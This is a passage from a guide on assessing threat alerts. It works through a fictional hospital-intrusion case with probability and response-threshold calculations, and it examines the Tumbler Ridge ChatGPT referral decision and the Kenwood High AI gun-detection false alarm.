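| A hired tester with their own account | 36 | 18 | 36% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100% |

The new computer raises the chance that the account is stolen from 24% to 44%. The chance of an intrusion stays at 64% (20% + 44%), because half of the intruders and half of the testers have a new computer. An intrusion is therefore likely, even though no single explanation of the three is likely by itself.

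The provider could call the account's owner on a phone number that was on file before the new computer appeared. If the owner denies knowing about the messages, theft becomes more likely, though an owner who is the intruder would also have reason to deny writing them. The payment card identifies whoever pays for the account, who may not be the person typing. The security firm could say whether it employs the owner, but a thief might have borrowed the name of the owner's real employer.

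The provider can warn the hospital group without knowing any of this. It would need evidence about the cardholder before telling the police that this person is planning an attack, and it does not have that evidence.

The source row could read: "Our own logs confirm which account was used, but we don't know who was using it. The account may be stolen (44%), but the owner could also be an intruder or a hired tester. We have low confidence in that figure because it rests on rough estimates and nobody has contacted the owner. The user named a security firm, but nobody has verified this. We have no evidence of a sponsor. To settle who was behind the threat, we need to call the owner and the firm on independently verified numbers, and ask the hospital group whether it authorised the test."

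## Judging how bad the harm could be and how soon

The reviewer of the hospital alert estimates a 64% chance that the user is planning an intrusion. In the impact row of the checklist, they describe how much harm the threat could do if it is real and how soon that harm could begin.

Reviewers should judge impact as though the threat were certain and leave the probability in the evidence row. A single rating such as "medium risk" could mean either an unlikely catastrophe or a near-certain nuisance, and a later reader would not know which. Separate entries are also easier to update. If the hospital group confirms the contract, the probability of an intrusion falls to about 3.5%, but losing the patient records would be just as harmful as before. Separating the two also makes reviewers less likely to overrate weak evidence because the outcome is frightening.

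### Who would suffer, and could anyone undo it?

The reviewer can tell other people most of what they need to know about the harm by answering five questions, first for the likely harm and then for the worst credible harm. In the hospital case, suppose the likely harm is that an intruder copies patient records, and the worst credible harm is that the intruder locks the records server and destroys its backups. The numbers in this example are invented.

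| Question | Likely harm: copied records | Worst credible harm: locked server, no backups |
|---|---|---|
| Who would it affect? | Current and former patients | Patients and staff at all three hospitals, and nearby hospitals that take diverted ambulances |
| How many people? | About 200,000 | About 1,200 inpatients at once, plus new emergencies |
| How severe would it be? | Loss of privacy, fraud, possibly blackmail | Delayed treatment, possibly deaths |
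| Could anyone undo it? | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Staff might rebuild some records over several weeks, but could not reverse the effects of delayed treatment |
| Could it spread? | Yes, if the intruder sells the records | Yes, if the hospitals share a network |

A worst case is credible if the evidence suggests a way it could happen. This user asked how to get to the records server and which backup systems hospitals run, so losing both the server and the backups belongs in the row. Tampering with drug pumps would be worse, but nothing in the messages suggests it. Without this limit, nearly every alert about a hospital would have the same worst case, so the row would not help anyone decide which to handle first.

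The number of people affected can be misleading on its own. A failure of the parking payment system might annoy 5,000 drivers and be over by evening, while a delay to one emergency operation could kill someone.

### Two public severity schemes

An organisation can borrow a severity scale instead of inventing one. Two well-known American schemes work in very different ways.

The first is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to fix a software flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, developed its version with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The analyst does not add up points, but answers four questions and follows the branches of a decision tree:

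- **Exploitation:** Are attackers already using the flaw, has someone published a working method, or neither?
- **Automation:** Could an attacker automate the steps needed to exploit it?
- **Technical impact:** Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the software?
- **Mission and well-being:** How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's welfare depend on the software? The answer is "high" if the software is essential or if its failure could do irreversible harm, such as several deaths.

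Each of the 36 possible combinations leads to one of four results. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

Suppose the hospital group's login page has the flaw the user asked about, the published script works as an attack, and it can run unattended. The page protects essential systems, so the result is "Attend". If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the result becomes "Act". Neither result depends on whether the attacker would gain total or partial control, so the analyst can skip that question and find out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

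The second scheme is the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which US federal agencies adopted in 2016 alongside a presidential directive on cyber incidents. It rates a whole incident by its effect on the country.

| Level | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | An imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the stability of the government or American lives |
| 4, Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy or other national interests |
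| 3, High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on those interests |
| 2, Medium | May have an impact on them |
| 1, Low | Unlikely to have an impact on them |
| 0, Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

The schema gives different agencies a common label, and incidents at level 3 or above count as significant. But the labels mix probability with harm, because much of the difference between levels 1, 2 and 3 is in the words "unlikely", "may" and "likely". Level 0 also covers both trivial events and possible but unconfirmed disasters. The hospital alert might be level 0 today and level 3 or 4 if the intrusion is real, so a reviewer using the schema should write "level 3 or 4 if real".

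SSVC is more useful for choosing what to do next, because its results are priorities for action. The schema is better for telling a minister or a hospital director how serious an incident is. Neither requires the analyst to record when the harm could start.

Reviewers may also come across an older scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scale, in NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents, covers the effect on services, the effect on information, and how hard recovery would be. In April 2025, NIST replaced that guide with Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, which organises its advice around the broader Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The three ratings are still sensible, but a checklist that cites the 2012 edition as NIST's current guidance is out of date.

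### The impact horizon and the deadline for review

The impact horizon is the time from now until the harm could occur, together with how long its effects would last. The time until the harm sets the deadline for the review:

time left to decide = time until the earliest serious harm − time the response needs

In the hospital case, the supposed test would begin 61 hours after the alert. But the user is the only source for that time, and someone may already have tried the login page. Suppose the provider's engineers estimate that an intruder could lock the records server as early as six hours after the alert. To prevent this, the provider would need about two hours to find a trustworthy phone number, reach the hospital group's head of security and wait for staff to take the login page offline.

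6 hours − 2 hours = 4 hours

The alert arrived at 09:00 on Wednesday, so someone has to decide by 13:00. All the checks described so far have to fit into those four hours. A reviewer who trusted the Friday start time would think there were 59 hours left.

The response time should come from a drill or a past case. Two hours may be realistic on a weekday morning, but if the hospital's switchboard takes three hours to find the right person at night, reviewers have only one hour to assess the same threat. Each response has its own deadline. The provider can suspend the account in minutes, so it could leave that decision until almost 15:00. However, suspension would not stop an intruder who already has a way in.

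If finishing the review would leave no time to prevent the harm, the reviewer should first take a protective step that is easy to reverse, then finish the review. Strategic Air Command did this in June 1980 when its crews started their engines.

| Kind of harm | When it could begin | Example | How to use the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Before a normal review could finish | A camera detects a gun in a school corridor | Protect people first, then complete the review |
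| Near-term | Within days or weeks, but after a normal review | Someone plans an intrusion for Friday | Look for the fact most likely to change the decision |
| Slow | Gradually, over months or years | Criminals use stolen patient records for fraud | Find the last moment when someone could prevent the harm |

Harm that unfolds slowly may still need to be prevented early. Patients might suffer fraud for years after their records are stolen, but the best chance to prevent it ends when the intruder copies the records. For slow harms, the reviewer should therefore count the time until the best chance of prevention ends, not until the first victim notices the harm.

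The impact row for the hospital alert could read: "If real, the likely harm is the theft of about 200,000 patients' records, which nobody could undo. The worst credible harm is the loss of the records server and its backups at three hospitals, which could delay treatment and possibly cause deaths. Serious harm could begin by 15:00 on Wednesday and last for weeks, or for years if the intruder sells the records. Warning the hospital group takes two hours, so we must decide by 13:00."

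### When a severe threat has no date

Some people describe terrible violence without saying when it might happen. The formula then has no starting figure. The timing is unknown, and the missing date alone doesn't justify writing "not imminent" and moving on.

The reviewer can estimate the earliest time the person could act by considering what they would need to carry out the threat. Someone who has a gun and lives near the target could act today, while someone who is still asking how to buy one may need days or weeks. If the reviewer does not know whether the person has a gun, the entry should be "could be today; access to weapons unknown".

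A case like this also needs a review date and a list of events that would reopen it sooner, such as a new account, a purchase or the mention of a place. Closing the account makes this harder because the provider can no longer see what the person writes.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been writing about gun violence. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers, reports that the system flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to tell the police. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement.

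OpenAI answered yes to the first question and banned the account. It decided against a referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026).

The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not catch this one.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Another 27 people were injured (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI found her second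 account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary sent the letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had since adopted more flexible referral criteria, which do not require a stated target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

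OpenAI's new test still requires a threat to be credible and imminent. The main change is that reviewers now look for signs of risk instead of signs of planning. A user who writes obsessively about shootings and seems close to acting could meet the new test without describing a plan.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the revision started before the killings. She did not mention anyone applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. If reviewers had done that before February, they might have referred this account in time. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Any organisation that changes its threshold should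 also reassess its recent closed cases, starting with those that fell just short of the old threshold.

### The lawsuits and the Canadian bill

OpenAI and the parties suing it disagree about how the company made the June 2025 decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The husband of the educational assistant who died makes a similar claim in a separate lawsuit, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. He alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says that Altman was not involved.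 No court has ruled on these claims.

In September, 30 more plaintiffs sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, bringing the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's leaving mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province's attorney general had also complained that OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, a US judge ruled that most of the chats could become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted.

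A few days later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of the attacker's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The court will hear the motion in February 2027. Its ruling may settle whether OpenAI had that duty, but a reviewer can have good reason to warn someone even when the law does not require it.

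Canada's government is also considering Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, called it an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. In October, the justice minister tabled a statement on how the bill could affect constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among these rights. Both matter when a company reads private conversations and passes them to the police.

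### The case for and against a lower threshold

The strict test can miss a real plan because the user may have made it in a notebook, in their head or through another account, leaving no sign of it in the chat. OpenAI told the court in its defence that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any of the plaintiffs. This also suggests that a reviewer waiting for a named target might never have seen one.

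Evidence of when an attack will happen can also arrive too late to help. The husband's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT's last message to the attacker came on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If that is true, a reviewer who waited for a date before acting would have had hours at most to find the message, judge it and reach the local police.

A lower threshold would lead OpenAI to report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Many users write about violence because they are frightened, angry or working on a story. A police visit could traumatize them, and others might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny rate of mistaken referrals could affect thousands of people.

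A referral can have serious consequences while the facts are still in dispute. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag, according to Rijo. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The published facts do not show whether the referral saved a child's life or led to the jailing of a man who would not have acted.

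Other referrals seem to have been easier decisions. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a gym car park and claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic reported a woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office.

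The Florida man's messages contained a target, a means and a time, so OpenAI would probably have referred him under the old test too. His case supports having a referral system, but it does not help us decide whether to lower the threshold, because we would need to know about the people who meet only the new test.

### Why one miss cannot settle the threshold

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the old threshold let through at least one person who went on to kill. Nobody can tell from this case how much harm a lower threshold would do, because it doesn't show how many other accounts looked the same to reviewers but belonged to people who harmed nobody.

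Suppose a provider's strict test has missed one killer, and the case is widely known. The provider would refer 500 more people a year under a looser test. The table gives two possibilities, with invented numbers.

| | Few real plans missed | Many real plans missed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people referred | 500 | 500 |
| People with a real plan | 1 | 25 |
| People with no plan | 499 | 475 |
| People with no plan for each real plan found | 499 | 19 |

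The looser test is much easier to justify if it finds 25 real plans than if it finds one. But the public might hear about only one attack in either case, because the other 24 people in the last column could abandon their plans or be stopped by a relative.

Hindsight makes the case look clearer than it was, because every violent message seems like a warning once people know about the killings. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same problem, since the people applying the new criteria already knew the outcome. A fairer test would mix this account with others from the same month, hide the outcomes, and ask reviewers which ones they would refer. Even if reviewers chose this account, a referral would have prevented the attack only if the police had found the user and had the grounds and means to act.

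Every threshold short of reporting everyone will eventually miss someone. A provider that lowered its threshold after each miss would end up reporting anyone who mentioned violence, while raising it after each wrongful arrest would eventually mean reporting nobody. The choice of threshold depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

OpenAI already has some of the information needed, and could publish how many accounts it referred, how many it banned without a referral, and what happened afterwards in a random sample of both groups. Solomon's request could also show how many of the past year's flagged cases would cross the new threshold but not the old one. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

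## Choosing a response and making sure it is carried out

The reviewer of the hospital alert has until 13:00 to decide what to do about a 64% chance that the user is planning an intrusion. Whether 64% is high enough depends on the response. That probability may justify pausing an account for a day but not sending police to someone's home.

### The response threshold

The response threshold is the probability above which a response does more good than harm. It depends on what the response would cost if the threat were false, and how much loss it would prevent if the threat were real. For a threat with probability *p*:

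average benefit = *p* × loss prevented

average cost = (1 − *p*) × cost of acting wrongly

The response is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens when *p* is above:

response threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + loss prevented)

Suppose the provider is considering two responses. In the first, the provider suspends the account for 24 hours, and the hospital group takes its login page offline while it checks whether it booked a test. In the second, the provider bans the account permanently and refers its owner to the police.

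All the harm figures here are invented. A mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm, mainly a tester's lost day and some trouble for hospital staff who work from home. Banning an innocent person and reporting them to the police does 10 units. If the threat is real, either response would prevent 20 units of harm.

- Temporary pause: 1 ÷ (1 + 20) = 4.8%
- Ban and police referral: 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 33%

The evidence row produced three probabilities: 64% if the hosting company's logs are genuine, 30% if the "logs" only repeat the user's own request, and 3.5% if the logs are genuine but the hospital group confirms the contract. The table gives the average result of each response compared with doing nothing.

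| Response | At 64% | At 30% | At 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Gain of 12.4 | Gain of 5.3 | Loss of 0.3 |
| Ban and police referral | Gain of 9.2 | Loss of 1.0 | Loss of 9.0 |

The reviewer can recommend the pause without finding out where the logs came from, because 30% and 64% are both far above 4.8%. But the origin of the logs matters a great deal when deciding on the ban.

A response whose threshold is met is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better. At 64% the ban is worthwhile, but the pause is preferable because it prevents the same loss at a lower cost. The ban is the better choice only if it prevents more loss than the pause. Suppose a thief would return with a new account after the pause, so that the pause prevents a loss of only 12. The ban and referral would then prevent 8 more units of loss for 9 more units of cost, and would be worth adding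 above 9 ÷ (9 + 8) = 53%.

The provider should also use the probability that matches the response. The 64% is the chance that someone is planning an intrusion, but a police referral that names the account's owner is right only if the owner is the intruder. In the source row, that chance is 20%, because the account may well be stolen. This is below the 33% threshold for a referral, so the provider should not refer the owner yet.

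### How the answer changes with the costs

Different costs can reverse the decision:

| Response and assumption | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented | Threshold | Justified at 64%? | At 30%? | At 3.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, as above | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pause, if it also locks out doctors on call | 5 | 20 | 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pause, if the intrusion could cause deaths | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
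| Ban and referral, as above | 10 | 20 | 33% | Yes | No | No |
| Ban and referral, if police might jail an innocent person | 40 | 20 | 67% | No | No | No |
| Ban and referral, if the intrusion could cause deaths | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | Yes | Yes | No |

Very large estimated losses lower the threshold so far that almost every alert crosses it. At a threshold of 0.5%, the provider would pause all 5,090 accounts that its detector flags, 5,000 of them harmless. That would be worthwhile if each of the 90 real threats would cause a loss of 200, but not if the reviewer had simply imagined the worst. This is another reason to allow only credible worst cases in the impact row.

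A response that might fail also prevents less than the whole loss on average. If the pause has a 50% chance of stopping the intruder, it prevents an expected 10 units of loss, and its threshold rises to 9%.

Nobody can measure precisely how much harm a mistake would do, and the people it harms are often not the people the response protects. A low threshold protects the hospital's patients but harms an innocent account holder. It makes sense for an organisation to agree on rough estimates of these harms before an alert arrives, with somebody representing the people it might wrongly accuse. Otherwise a frightened reviewer can choose whatever estimates support the decision they already want to make.

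### A ladder of responses

Most organisations have more than two options. The table arranges them from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Response | In the hospital case | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | Ask the hosting company for its original logs | There is nothing to reverse, but it takes time |
| Watch more closely | Read the account's new messages as they arrive | Yes, by stopping |
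| Warn the people at risk | Phone the hospital group's head of security | Partly; the provider can correct the warning but cannot take it back |
| Restrict temporarily | Pause the account and take the login page offline | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Restrict permanently | Ban the account | Partly, if the user appeals |
| Call in people who can use force | Refer the owner to the police | No |

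The reviewer should usually choose the lowest step that would prevent the harm in time, which may mean skipping or combining steps. Phoning the hospital group is especially useful because it both warns the people at risk and answers the most important question in the case. The caller should describe the security firm's involvement as an unverified claim, since careless wording could lose an innocent firm a client.

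The last step also ends the reviewer's control over the case. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that a school system loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A reviewer who later discovers a mistake can call the police but can't order them to turn back.

### When to wait

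Waiting is worthwhile if an answer is likely to arrive before the deadline and could change the response. At 10:00 on Wednesday, the provider has time to spend half an hour finding the hosting company's logs before deciding on a ban, but it should not wait until Thursday for the user to send a letter of authorisation. At a 64% chance of an intrusion, the expected loss is 0.64 × 20 = 12.8 units from doing nothing and 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 units from an unnecessary pause.

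A reversible step, such as pausing an account, helps only if someone uses the extra time to review the case. A pause that nobody reviews becomes a ban that nobody decided on, so it should end automatically unless a named person renews it. A pause can also alert an intruder, who may delete evidence or attack sooner, so the provider should save the account's records before pausing it and be on the phone with the hospital group when it does.

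### Checking that the response worked

For each action, the reviewer should write down an observation that would show it had worked, and when to look for it. An entry such as "Account paused" records what the provider did but doesn't show whether the hospital is safe.

In this case, the provider can check that the account has sent nothing since the pause, including through any API keys. It can also search for new accounts that use the same payment card or computer. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account shows why this search is necessary. The hospital group can try to open the login page from outside its network, look for unfamiliar logins since Tuesday night, and confirm that it has a backup an intruder could not reach. If staff find an intruder already inside the network, the stage changes from "preparation, possibly attempt" to "success", and closing the login page is no longer enough.

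Warnings need the same check. An email in someone's inbox has not warned them, so the entry should record who replied and when.

### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. A camera running Omnilert's software picked out something in Allen's hand. Omnilert's monitoring staff thought that it looked like a gun and forwarded the image. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline eight days later:

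| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

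Body camera footage shows officers approaching the students with guns drawn and then handcuffing them, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026). The officers found no gun; Allen had been holding a bag of crisps.

The people responsible for reviewing the alert assessed it correctly within two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal passed on the same alert as if it were still active. Officers might have doubted a computer's reading of a blurry image, but they were responding to a person's report of a weapon, even though nobody at the school had seen one.

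In November 2025, The Banner, a Baltimore news site, reported the findings of the inspector general's investigation. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Anyone who did this could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that officers had cleared the grounds.

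School officials said administrators had received Omnilert training in person, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records. The rules may also have been unclear. In The Banner's first report on the incident, the school system's spokesperson said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff.

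The investigators also found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand and had shown no racial bias. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding on bias and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. A finding about the software doesn't show what the principal would have done. Software can make more mistakes about one group than another even if it doesn't consider race, so comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a stronger test.

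Across Baltimore County, only 4% of the objects the software flagged became alerts, and fewer than 1% of those thousands of alerts required a call to the police. That means at most about 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects led to a required police call.

Despite these figures, officials may have had good reason to act on the alert. If stopping a school shooting does 1,000 times as much good as sending armed police by mistake does harm, police should respond when the probability of a real threat is above about 0.1%, and a typical alert might meet that threshold. But a two-minute review can lower the probability far below it. The review would delay the response to a real gun by two minutes, which is a serious drawback, but sending armed officers to thousands of alerts would eventually get someone hurt. Once the reviewers had recognised the mistake, there was no longer any reason to send anyone.

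### The students' lawsuit

Allen and the three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

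No court has ruled on their allegations, several of which go beyond the published findings:

- The software put the probability of a gun at 90%, Matthews reports. If so, the score was a poor guide to the danger, although alerts with high scores may have been real more often than the average alert.
- The principal took no steps to check whether the alert was still active, and sent a screenshot that the resource officer forwarded to the police. The principal told the inspector general's investigators about trying to contact safety staff, but the published account does not establish whether this was before or after the call to the resource officer.
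- Six police cars had surrounded the students by 7:21 p.m., two minutes before the first officer arrived in the official timeline.
- The principal later texted staff, "It was a bag of chips", with four laughing emojis, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026).
- School officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", in words quoted by Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*. This seems too strong, because three officials did review and cancel the alert. The evidence for a weak procedure after cancellation is much better.

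Omnilert has apologised to the students but defends its system. It argues that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. This last claim is consistent with the inspector general's account, in which the principal received the cancellation but did not notice it.

The police department said its officers responded appropriately to the information they had. That may be true of the officers, but the department had better information. One of its staff had helped to cancel the alert, and nine others had received the original notification.

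### Four items to settle before closing an alert

The checklist's response row should end with four items, each of which addresses something that went wrong at Kenwood.

The form should name one person who can decide that an alert needs the police. At Kenwood, the safety office had that job, but the principal could start a police response without that office. Baltimore County has since told administrators to take concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. That is an improvement, but it is unclear who decides if the two disagree. Unclear responsibility also causes problems in emergencies that don't involve AI. After a lockdown in another Maryland district, a review submitted to the Maryland Center for School Safety found that messages to parents were late, partly because staff were unsure which office should send the first one.

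The decision-maker needs a deputy for evenings and holidays. The rule should cover only what the detector flagged, so a teacher who sees a gun should still call the police at once.

Everyone who received the alert also needs to know when it has been cancelled. Kenwood showed that a second text message is not enough. A better design would put the current status at the top of every screen, including the video page, so that nobody could enlarge the image without seeing the word "cancelled". People who forward an alert should add the new recipients to the notification list. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers, and telling those officers when a call began with an AI alert.

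Sending alerts to fewer people would make this easier. In Charles County, also in Maryland, schools use the same software, but only the security team receives the alerts. Its head, Jason Stoddard, said in October 2025 that the district had had no false positives. But he also described contacting parents about children with toy weapons, so he may define false positives narrowly. Baltimore County is also much larger. The risk of a short list is that nobody else will see an alert the security team misses.

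The inspector general's office recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators. Training should help, but changing the screen is likely to be more reliable, because people forget their training, especially when they think a student has a gun.

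The reviewer should record the reason for the decision as well as the result. An entry that reads only "Cancelled" leaves a worried colleague wondering whether the reviewers saw what the colleague saw. The colleague could check their own view against a fuller entry, such as "Cancelled at 7:06 p.m.; three people examined the image and video; the object is not a gun."

The form should state what would reopen the case. For a camera alert, this might be a new image, a witness, or a threat made by the same person. The principal's report at 7:17 contained the image the safety staff had already examined, so it should not have reopened the case. The Lawyers' Committee suggests requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This makes sense when the evidence has not changed, but new evidence of a gun should go to the police without waiting for agreement.

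### The completed hospital form

Suppose the hosting company confirms at 10:40 on Wednesday that the connection logs are its own. The reviewer can then complete the form below, and Helen Marsh, the provider's fictional incident lead, approves it at 11:00.

If the hospital group confirms the contract, the probability falls to 3.5%, below the 4.8% threshold for a pause. But it would be about 7% with the highest plausible base rate, so the form also requires a call to the account's owner before the pause ends.

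| Row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat type | Possible intrusion into the hospital group's network. Preparation, possibly attempt; permission unconfirmed. It could also be an authorised test, a training exercise or research for fiction. |
| Past cases | Base rate 1.8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 3.5%, from all of this detector's alerts. Twelve earlier alerts named a hospital: three were authorised tests and nine are unverified. This case differs from most in having a named target and a start time. |
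| Evidence | The addresses belong to the hospital group, and the hosting company's logs contain connection attempts on Tuesday night. Probability 64%, with a range of 47% to 78%. Confidence is low. Still missing: whether the group booked a test. |
| Source | Unknown. An intruder with a stolen account (44%), a hired tester (36%) or an intruder with their own account (20%). Confidence is low, and there is no evidence of a sponsor. |
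| Impact and its horizon | Likely harm if real: theft of about 200,000 patients' records. Worst credible harm: loss of the records server and its backups at three hospitals, with delayed treatment and possibly deaths. Could begin by 15:00 on Wednesday and last for weeks or years. |
| Response | Save the account's records. Phone the hospital group's head of security on an independently verified number and ask them to take the login page offline. Pause the account for 24 hours during the call. No ban or police referral yet, because the chance that the owner is the intruder is only 20%. |
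| Reason, and cost if wrong | The 64% is far above the 4.8% threshold for a pause. If the alert is false, a tester loses up to a day and some hospital staff cannot work from home. |
| Decision-maker and deadline | Helen Marsh; deputy, the night incident lead. Start the call at 11:00, and no later than 13:00. |
| Check that it worked | By 15:00, the hospital group confirms that nobody can open the login page from outside, that it has found no unfamiliar logins and that its backups are safe. The provider confirms that the account is inactive and searches for linked accounts. |
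| Who must hear of any change | The hospital group's head of security, the hosting company, and the provider's enforcement and verification teams. Each must acknowledge the message. The account's owner receives notice of the pause and how to appeal. |
| What would end the pause | The hospital group confirms a contract naming the firm, the user and the Friday start, and the owner confirms sending the messages. |
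| What would lead to stronger action | The group denies booking a test, or finds an intruder. Marsh then extends the pause and helps the group report the intrusion to the police, naming the owner only if new evidence points to them. |
| What would reopen the case after closure | New connection attempts, a linked account asking about the same hospitals, or activity outside the terms of the contract. |

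## Arranging the form and dividing the work between people and AI

The completed hospital form has 13 entries, but a reviewer could still read the detector's score first and fill in the rest to match it. Reviewers' answers can depend on what they see beforehand and how much work each answer takes. An organisation that lets AI draft some entries also has to choose which ones.

### Accepting the machine's verdict

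People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, a habit called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

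| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product was fictional, and few real products would be right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. Still, even very experienced radiologists were misled more than half the time.

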